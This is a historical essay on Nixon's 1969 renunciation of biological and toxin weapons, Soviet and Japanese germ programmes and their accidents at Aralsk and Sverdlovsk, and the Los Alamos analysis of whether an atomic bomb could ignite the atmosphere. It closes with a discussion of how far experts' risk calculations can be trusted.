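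Much of the remaining discussion was about presentation. Nixon thought he could take "a forthcoming position" and wanted a positive public statement that would show leadership while protecting national security. He proposed approving the Geneva Protocol without a formal reservation but with a statement that the United States needed tear gas and would use it.

### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

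The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, which Kissinger signed on the day of the announcement, contains the orders that followed. The United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, even in retaliation, and the Secretary of Defense would recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Research would continue for defensive purposes such as immunisation, and could include offensive aspects of germs where scientists needed to understand them to design a defence.

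Nixon restricted chemical weapons much less. He renounced their first use but kept them for deterrence and retaliation, and he left the stocks in Germany in place. He decided to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate with a statement that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The first item in the memorandum was an order to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare", a change Laird had been requesting since the summer.

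Laird fairly clearly wanted the public to see germs and gas as separate subjects, so that the government could give up biological weapons, which the armed forces hardly wanted, and defend the chemical weapons they did want. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who is sympathetic to this aim, thinks it largely failed, because Congress went on treating the two together and made it difficult to modernise the chemical stocks.

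Nixon also expected political credit. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, recorded in his diary that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have done this, and that it would give "our house liberals something to think about". The State Department's Office of the Historian says the announcement was also meant to make it easier for the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

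Meselson also argued, as he often repeated in later years, that the United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford. If it kept perfecting germ weapons, it would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a comparable scale. He thought the United States would be better off if those countries believed germ weapons were useless. The NSC staff had likewise described biological agents as relatively inexpensive and thought that virtually any industrial nation could make them.

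This last motive is a reason to be careful with Nixon's public statement. A president who wants to discourage other governments from acquiring a weapon will naturally stress how unpredictable it is, and is unlikely to mention trials in which it seemed to work. The secret papers are better evidence of what his advisers believed. The advisers doubted that biological weapons could be controlled, but they wrote much less about epidemics than Nixon's statement suggests.

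### The test of toxins

Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as the botulinum toxin that causes botulism. They do not multiply or spread from person to person. Nixon did not mention them in his statement, and by December the *New York Times* was reporting a dispute inside the government over whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons.

Whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons mattered because Nixon had kept chemical weapons and renounced biological ones. According to a memorandum of 18 December from Michael Guhin of the NSC staff, the toxin stocks included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that causes severe but usually temporary illness. The Joint Chiefs thought that only the second toxin deserved further research.

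On 31 December Kissinger ordered another study. When officials met to discuss it on 29 January 1970, he began by asking what a toxin was. Vincent McRae, from the government's Office of Science and Technology, said the basic distinction was whether the agent replicates. If it doesn't, he thought, the government should treat it as a chemical. DuBridge had taken the same view in December.

If Nixon had renounced germs because they might spread out of control, he should have been willing to keep toxins, which do not reproduce. Officials gave him three options: allow all toxin weapons, allow only those that chemists could synthesise without bacteria, or limit the whole programme to defensive research. The Joint Chiefs wanted to reserve the right to make toxins by either method. David Packard, Laird's deputy, pointed out that the United States did not yet know how to make them without bacteria,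 and the Pentagon's civilian leaders favoured research into how to do it.

Nixon chose the most restrictive option, under which the United States gave up toxin weapons regardless of how they were made. The White House announced the decision on 14 February, and National Security Decision Memorandum 44 followed on 20 February.

The reasons were probably partly practical. As long as the toxins came from bacteria, the government would have needed factories for growing dangerous bacteria, and outsiders could not easily have told these from factories for germ weapons. DuBridge had warned in December that the government needed the world to keep believing it would carry out the November decision. Meselson circulated another paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, in January. The practical argument applies less well to synthetic toxins, but it would have been awkward to explain why the same poison was acceptable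 from one factory and not from another. The toxins also offered little military advantage.

| | Multiplies after release? | Military support for keeping it | What Nixon did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons | Yes | Weak: the Joint Chiefs asked to keep them, then gave way | Gave them up |
| Toxins | No | Weak: the Joint Chiefs wanted the option but saw promise in only one | Gave them up |
| Lethal chemical weapons | No | Strong | Kept them for retaliation |

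Military support for a weapon predicts all three decisions, while a weapon's ability to multiply predicts only two. But three decisions are a small sample, and they were not independent, since Nixon gave up toxins partly to protect the credibility of what he had said about germs. The toxin decision therefore can't rule out that uncontrollability influenced the November decision, though it does show that Nixon was willing to give up a weapon of this kind without that reason.

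Nixon would probably have given up germ weapons even if they had stayed exactly where the attacker put them. They would still have taken days or weeks to work, nuclear weapons would still have done the same job faster, and the critics would still have objected. Uncontrollability was a real reason for the decision, but one among several, and it counted mostly because it made the weapons less useful to a commander. The fear of worldwide epidemics seems to have been mainly a public justification.

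In July 1970 Laird reported plans to destroy the stocks and to cut annual spending on biological research from about $20 million to $10 million. The Pentagon would also give up control of the laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the factory at Pine Bluff, which made the renunciation harder to reverse than Kissinger's staff had imagined in October 1969. But in 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small store of its own, including shellfish toxin and 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders.

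### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons at the disarmament talks in Geneva in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Kissinger's advisers thought the United States could support the British draft only if its own programme was purely defensive. Nixon's decision therefore removed the main obstacle to American support, and NSDM 35 committed the United States to the draft's principles.

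The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty to ban both chemical and biological weapons. This would have required the United States to give up the gas that Laird was trying to protect. In March 1971 the Soviet government accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in August the two governments put forward identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for use as weapons, though they may keep what they need for protective and other peaceful purposes.

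The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. Kissinger's advisers had seen this weakness in the British draft in 1969, and some officials feared that accepting a treaty without on-site inspections would make it harder to insist on them in other treaties. The United States could tolerate the lack of inspections more easily for germs than for nuclear missiles because it had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, and it was relying on nuclear weapons to deter a large germ attack.

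Nixon sent the convention to the Senate on 10 August 1972 (Byron, 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*). The Senate did not approve it until December 1974, when it also approved the Geneva Protocol after a long argument over tear gas and herbicides. The convention came into force in March 1975.

Wampler, drawing on Guillemin, thinks the Soviet leadership suspected that the United States had never really given up biological weapons. General Rothschild had boasted in print of what brucellosis could do to the Soviets, and the American defensive programme still left room for research into offensive uses. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own germ weapons programme.

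## Self-spreading weapons that were built anyway

Japan kept developing germ weapons after its own soldiers had reportedly caught diseases from them. The Soviet Union expanded its programme while the United States was closing its own, and continued it after a laboratory leak killed dozens of people in a Soviet city.

### Zhejiang, 1942

In April 1942 American bombers raided Tokyo and flew on towards China. The Japanese army responded with a campaign through Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai, to destroy airfields that the Americans might use again. As the army withdrew that summer, its germ-warfare units spread disease behind it to infect returning Chinese troops and civilians. The essay *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* ranks the Zhejiang attacks among Japan's best-documented germ attacks.

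Historians know much less about how many people died, and estimates vary so widely that they can only be guesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Japan* puts Chinese deaths from all of Japan's germ attacks at tens of thousands, and perhaps 200,000. EBSCO's *Unit 731*, a reference article, gives estimates from 30,000 to more than 500,000.

The figures for Japanese troops are no more reliable. EBSCO reports that a field test in 1942 accidentally gave cholera to more than a thousand Japanese soldiers. A much larger figure, over 10,000 casualties and 1,700 deaths, comes from a Japanese prisoner whom the Americans questioned later in the war. The death count relies on his memory of a document he said he had seen at a headquarters in Nanjing, and he thought the true number was higher because officers understated bad news. Cholera was also common in wartime China, so some of the men may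 have caught it naturally rather than from the work of Unit 731, the best known of the germ-warfare units. Japanese soldiers probably did fall ill from their own side's germs, but the reported number could be wrong by a factor of ten.

After the accident, according to EBSCO, Unit 731 concentrated on putting germs into bombs and artillery shells, including a bomb that would scatter plague-infested fleas. These weapons would have kept Japanese troops further from the disease, much as gas shells had kept gunners further from the gas. Japanese aircraft had already dropped infected fleas on the city of Ningbo in 1940. The cholera changed, at most, how the army meant to deliver the germs, and Japan went on to plan attacks on American cities.

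### The Soviet programme

*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) traces the Soviet biological weapons programme to a secret decree of 1928. Its staff learned early that the germs could escape. In 1937 A. L. Berlin, deputy director of the army's germ laboratory, unknowingly caught plague during a vaccine experiment and then travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people there, and all three died. Health officials acted quickly enough to prevent an epidemic in the city.

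From 1936 the Soviet army tested germs in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, in Central Asia. They included plague and smallpox, which pass from person to person. The army chose the site as a precaution, because the wind usually blew from north to south in the testing season and the mainland was about 125 kilometres away in that direction. Tucker and Zilinskas consider the risk to towns extremely low.

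Shortly after the Soviet Union agreed to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, ordered a large expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The army created a new directorate to run its share. A second branch, Biopreparat, operated some 40 facilities under the cover of a civilian drug industry. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed about 60,000 people.

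Serguei Popov worked in Biopreparat's laboratories for more than 16 years. In commentaries that Tucker and Zilinskas published with their report, he describes a project called Ferment, begun in the mid-1970s, which aimed to make smallpox more virulent and able to defeat the existing vaccine. The Soviet population depended on that vaccine too, so success would have made an accident at home harder to contain. This is one participant's account, though Popov also cites Soviet scientific papers on a related virus.

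Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's 1969 renunciation was a hoax and assumed that the Americans had just hidden their programme better. This suspicion was natural, since they were breaking the convention themselves. But Alibek joined the programme only in the mid-1970s, so his account is better evidence of what its staff believed than of why the Politburo gave its order. Distrust of the renunciation also can't explain how the programme began, because the programme was already 41 years old by then.

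### Smallpox at Aralsk

In mid-July 1971 the research ship *Lev Berg* left Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the Aral Sea. A 24-year-old fisheries expert came home from the voyage in August with a fever, followed by a rash. Her doctor did not recognise the disease as smallpox, which the country had not reported for ten years. Her nine-year-old brother caught it, and then eight other people. A young woman and two infants, all unvaccinated, died. The authorities stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination, but kept it secret from the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required them to report it.

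Soviet investigators thought the fisheries expert had caught smallpox in a port where the ship stopped, or that the virus had come from Afghanistan, where the disease was still common. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, concluded instead that the virus had drifted to the ship from an open-air weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island. The expert told him by telephone in 2002 that she had never gone ashore. The ship had passed within about 15 kilometres of the island around 30 July, and she fell ill around 11 August, which fits the 11 to 15 days that smallpox usually takes to cause symptoms.

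The commentaries show that this was far from settled. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist, pointed out that the Soviet report gives conflicting dates and has the woman buying a towel, some fabric and a dress at a market in one of the ports. The report also mentions a friend on board who fell ill a day before she did. Janet Gilsdorf, a physician, added that governments in the region had reasons to hide smallpox, so the lack of reported cases in the ports is weak evidence that there were none. The woman herself, however, said that nobody else on the ship became ill. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist, thought this was because her work kept her on deck for long periods, including at night.

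Zelicoff also suggested that the strain might be unusually deadly and resistant to vaccine. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, accepted that a test might have caused the outbreak but rejected this claim about the strain. The woman had recovered so quickly that she left four days later to get married. All seven survivors had been vaccinated once, in childhood, most of them more than 20 years earlier, which was long enough for the protection to fade.

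A weapons test still seems the more likely source of the outbreak at Aralsk. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that testing on the island had led to it. He is an imperfect witness because he had earlier defended a false official explanation of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, but his admission about Aralsk embarrassed his own side. If he was right, the army took precautions that protected the towns but overlooked a passing ship. The Politburo ordered the weapons program expanded the year after the outbreak.

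### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues worked out which explanation was right. Matthew Meselson, a biologist, had urged Kissinger in 1969 to give up germ weapons. When Soviet doctors presented the meat theory in the United States in 1988, he and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so on visits in 1992 and 1993 the team pieced the cases together from a government compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

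They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and plotted where each of them had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They put most workers at work, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, for a total of 60.

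Five patients helped to establish the date. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, but on Monday 2 April they began attending classes for military reservists at an army base in the strip, going home every evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from the local airport show that between those two dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings.

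Sheep and cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages south of the city, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19, and all six lie on the same line. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases fell along a line downwind of a military laboratory. Autopsies had separately shown that the people who died had inhaled the spores (the tough, dormant form of the bacterium).

Meselson and colleagues also estimated how much anthrax had escaped. In a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, ten of about 450 workers, or roughly 2%, caught the disease. The researchers assumed that inhaling 8,000 spores would kill half the people exposed to that dose, and used experiments on monkeys to estimate how much susceptibility varies between individuals. On those assumptions, nine spores each would kill 2%. They then modelled how the cloud thinned as it travelled and calculated a release of about four billion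 spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Different assumptions about susceptibility gave an estimate 150 times as large, or nearly a gram.

The team could not say what had caused the release. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the main part of the city. That estimate is hard to reconcile with such a small release, since about 24,000 people would have died even if all of Sverdlovsk had suffered the pipe workshop's 2% death rate. The actual toll is also somewhat uncertain, as Tucker and Zilinskas put it at 85 or more.

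The outbreak did not spread from person to person and ended within weeks. Local officials had trees and buildings washed, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The weapons programme kept growing and peaked between 1985 and 1988. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, then scaled it back by secret decree. Boris Yeltsin had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In 1992, as Russian president, he admitted that the programme had violated the convention for some 20 years and ordered it closed.

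### Accusations since then

The United States does not believe that the programme ever fully closed. A bill in the U.S. Congress quotes the State Department's 2021 finding that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program". In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department alleges that China's military continued research in 2024 on germs and toxins with possible military uses, partly with the help of AI, and that work in the other three countries raises concerns about whether they are keeping to the treaty.

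All four governments belong to the convention and reject accusations that they have broken it. Russia in turn accuses the United States of supporting military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denies. In November 2022, Russia asked the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a country has an offensive biological weapons programme. American intelligence agencies had no firm evidence of the Soviet programme in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, when it was large and active, so a lack of public proof today is weak evidence that a country has no programme. The agencies also wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had one.

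### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Like a contagious disease, it can reach places its makers never chose.

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet on its network. The worm did little damage in such places because its makers had designed it to act only on equipment like that at Natanz, a kind of targeting that the makers of a germ weapon have no comparable way to build in.

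NotPetya was far less selective. It appeared in Ukraine in June 2017 and destroyed data on the machines it reached. Within hours it had spread to multinational companies, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and a White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. It also reached Russia, where the steelmaker Evraz and the state-controlled oil company Rosneft reported attacks. Rosneft said it kept up production by switching to a reserve system. In February 2018 the American and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, which Russia denies. If they were right, Russia damaged its own firms, but there is no public evidence of whether the attackers foresaw and accepted this.

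### Why the danger did not stop them

Secrecy probably mattered a good deal. American critics could use the scandals over Utah and Okinawa against the whole programme. The families in Aralsk and Sverdlovsk had no such chance, because the state told them nothing or blamed bad meat. But this was a difference of degree, since the United States had also run secret germ trials in the 1960s.

Vaccine protection is a less convincing explanation. Vaccination stopped the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, so officials may have concluded that they could handle an accident. If so, it is odd that they then paid scientists to defeat the vaccine. Japan had even less reason for confidence if its troops really caught cholera by the thousands. Stuxnet's designers built in protection for bystanders, which may well have made it easier to approve.

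Nixon's advisers could give up germ weapons partly because they had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons and built germ weapons anyway, so having a substitute is not enough to make a government stop. Japan had no nuclear weapons to use instead in 1942. The obvious substitute for Stuxnet was an air strike on Natanz, which would have carried a much greater risk of war.

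The Soviet and American programmes perhaps differed most in who wanted them. Even the American Joint Chiefs soon gave way. A General Smirnov took daily charge of the Soviet programme in 1939, under Stalin, and was still directing the army's part of it in 1985.

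## Los Alamos and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a few American physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire and kill everyone on earth. They calculated that it would not, and the project went ahead. Much of what people now repeat about the scare comes from memories recorded years later, which differ in some important ways from the documents of the time.

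An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei can release energy through fusion, or joining together. But nuclei repel one another because they are all positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires an enormous temperature. An atomic bomb would produce enormous temperatures, and the air around it contains light nuclei.

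### Berkeley, 1942

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. According to the traditional account, the group quickly agreed that a fission bomb was feasible and spent the rest of the meeting on a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of a fission bomb to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

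Oppenheimer summarised the meeting in a memorandum of 20 August 1942. The physicists thought they had found a method for making a hydrogen bomb that was "guaranteed to work", but it took them another ten years to make one.

The story of the scare comes mainly from recollection. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan published a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide and become oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe checked the idea and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he returned.

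*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) also dates Oppenheimer's journey to the summer of 1942. He took the train from Berkeley, and Compton drove him to a lakeside holiday house in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says he set out from Los Alamos in July 1943, but the earlier date fits Bethe's account much better. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled that the two men decided they needed more experiments to be sure.

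Bethe seems to have grown more certain with age. In 1982 he said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that Teller had made unjustified assumptions, although in 1942 Bethe had thought the question worth a calculation. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that Compton considered the danger one of the main arguments for giving the bomb project a separate site. If Teller remembered correctly, the scare affected where the physicists worked, but not whether they built the bomb.

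### Before and after the Trinity test

At Los Alamos, Konopinski took over the problem. Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes Teller as saying that Konopinski proved a fusion reaction "could not spread under any circumstances". Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943 but never published it, so it is hard to say how complete the proof was when the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

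The best evidence is a letter Teller sent to the physicist Enrico Fermi three months after the test. He wrote that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists' conclusions then had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and he may have exaggerated the earlier uncertainty to make the new weapon look safer by comparison. Even so, the letter suggests that the calculations made before Trinity were good enough to reassure him but weaker than the later ones.

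Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. He worried instead that the initiator, a part he had helped design, might not work. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited, because the flash was so much longer and brighter than he expected.

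In 1946 the US Navy planned to explode atomic bombs at Bikini, including one underwater, and people began to worry that this might ignite the sea. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics.

Bethe (1946) answered such worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. A bomb contains a lot of inert material, which keeps the surrounding air or water down to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the main nuclear reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. The Sun can keep burning so slowly because its radiation takes a very long time to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot water would lose its heat almost at once.

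### Report LA-602

In August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why the air should not ignite in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They were unsure of some of the physics, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". If the air would not burn even on assumptions that made a fire more likely, they could be more confident that it would not actually burn.

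The argument compares how fast a region of very hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it.

1. The bomb heats the air until nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. Nitrogen is the main danger because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen.
2. Each fusion throws out fast fragments. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from making a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. The fragments hit other nuclei and heat them, which is the gain.
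3. The hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them. A fast electron gives off X-rays when it swerves past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away, which is the loss.
4. If the gain is larger, the region gets hotter and can ignite the air next to it. If the loss is larger, the region cools and the fire dies.

The report's "safety factor" is the loss divided by the gain:

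safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

A fusion reaction in the air can sustain itself only if the safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, is below 1. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that any two nuclei that touched at high energies would fuse. Even with this assumption, losses were thousands of times larger than gains at lower temperatures. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of only about 1.6 at a temperature of around 10 MeV, which they called "disquieting".

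The thin margin of 1.6 applies to air at 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, which is about 100,000 times the temperature that Bethe gave for the air around a bomb. The hot region would also have to be large, or the fragments would fly out of it before heating anything. The report considers a sphere 57 metres in radius. To heat it to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material without wasting any of the energy. Splitting that much would release roughly a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion.

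Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that a hydrogen bomb might be more likely than a fission bomb to ignite the atmosphere, because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. They therefore added a further safety margin from Compton scattering, in which an X-ray that bounces off a very fast electron usually takes energy from it. Most X-rays escape a small hot region before this can happen, but in a region large enough to keep a fire going, many would hit electrons on the way out and leave with more energy, so the air would cool faster. Compton scattering therefore becomes important in the same case where the margin of 1.6 might not be enough.

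Wiescher and Langanke read the report's summary as leaving open a danger from much larger bombs. But the next sentence of the summary, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes, states that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of that size.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident at the end of the report. They could not quite exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they pointed out that a fire which died within a few hundred metres might still spread radioactivity around the world. They concluded that the complexity of the argument and the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work "highly desirable".

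A recent result gave reason to want measurements. In 1945–46 physicists at Los Alamos measured how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Chadwick and colleagues report that the rate was a hundred times that of deuterium with itself, and much higher than anyone there had expected. The cause was a resonance, a coincidence of energies that makes a reaction far more likely. Bethe thought an unknown resonance was the greatest danger in estimates like his own. But he calculated that even the strongest possible resonance would leave air and water many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

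In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data mattered. The measured rate was lower than the rate assumed in LA-602. Halving the assumed rate, for example, would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to 3.2. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that for a bomb to ignite the oceans, the oceans would need to contain about twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

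### "Three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an article about Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly less. By her account, three in a million was Compton's limit rather than the result of the calculation. Horgan's retelling changes the number to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

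There are several reasons to doubt the figure. After Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities", he wrote; "it is simply impossible." He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

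It is also hard to see how the physicists could have arrived at such a number. LA-602 compares two rates of energy and gives their ratio. To get a probability, someone would have needed to estimate how likely the physicists were to be wrong, and none of the accounts describes anyone doing so. Teller did describe the wartime assurance as "one in a million", which later work improved to "one in many trillions", but he was probably speaking loosely. The figure is still well known, and some researchers have proposed that AI developers calculate a similar one.

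According to Buck, Compton also said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He may have felt this way in 1942, but the calculations were reassuring and he never had to choose. The choice would also have been harder than the remark suggests, because a German bomb would have carried the same danger. Stopping the American project would have protected the world only if Germany had stopped too.

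The Germans had heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the earth turning into a star. But Ball says Germany did not pursue the bomb seriously because its physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

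### How far to trust a calculation

Bethe was right that ignition is impossible. But in 1945 nobody could know this except by trusting the calculations, and calculations can be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they are really giving the chance on the condition that their argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and read the upright bar as "given". Then:

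P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the experts are right, multiplied by the chance that they are right, and the second is the risk if they are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they are wrong.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks good, so the chance that it contains a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. Even if it does, the chance of catastrophe is still low, say one in a thousand.

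P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The total would be almost the same if the report had claimed one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. By this argument, a decision-maker can learn very little from such a number, because the chance of a mistake is so much larger.

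Suppose the calculation, if sound, rules out ignition, so the formula's first term is zero, and suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed. The total chance of ignition then stays below Compton's supposed limit of three in a million only if the chance of ignition given a flawed calculation is below three in a thousand.

Nobody can measure these probabilities. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers. According to one statistical model, that rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That figure comes from biomedical research and may not fit physics. They also look at a safety analysis for an earlier particle collider, whose argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole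 argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

That collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the earth. But people can only make observations from a planet that has survived, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss flaws. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to set P(X|not A) very high.

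This last probability matters most for the atmosphere, and it was probably very small even in 1945. Even if Konopinski and Teller had been wrong about how often nitrogen fuses, the bomb would still have been far too weak to heat enough air. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments reduce the risk of error, since all of them would have to fail at once. Bethe had another independent argument. The elements in air and water are common in stars, and if they reacted quickly at stellar temperatures, the stars would already have used them up. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because physicists' estimates of those temperatures also depended on theory.

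Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way for it to do so. Not dropping it therefore seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Nitrogen fusion was different, because Teller had described how it might happen. The physicists were therefore right to check, though this doesn't mean they should have stopped, and Bridgman's question deserved a better answer than an assurance from experts.

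### The calculation that failed

Ord and colleagues' example of a serious failure in nuclear physics is Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. They give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, about two and a half times the middle of that range. The designers understood the general theory, but their model of the explosion left out the reaction that turned lithium-7 into tritium. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, so the extra supply greatly increased the yield. The fallout exposed islanders, servicemen and Japanese fishermen, and killed one of the fishermen.

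An error of the same size would have mattered in LA-602. If nitrogen had released energy two and a half times as fast as the report assumed, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, and energy losses alone would not have stopped the reaction. Stopping it would then have depended on the other two protections, the weakness of the bombs and Compton scattering.

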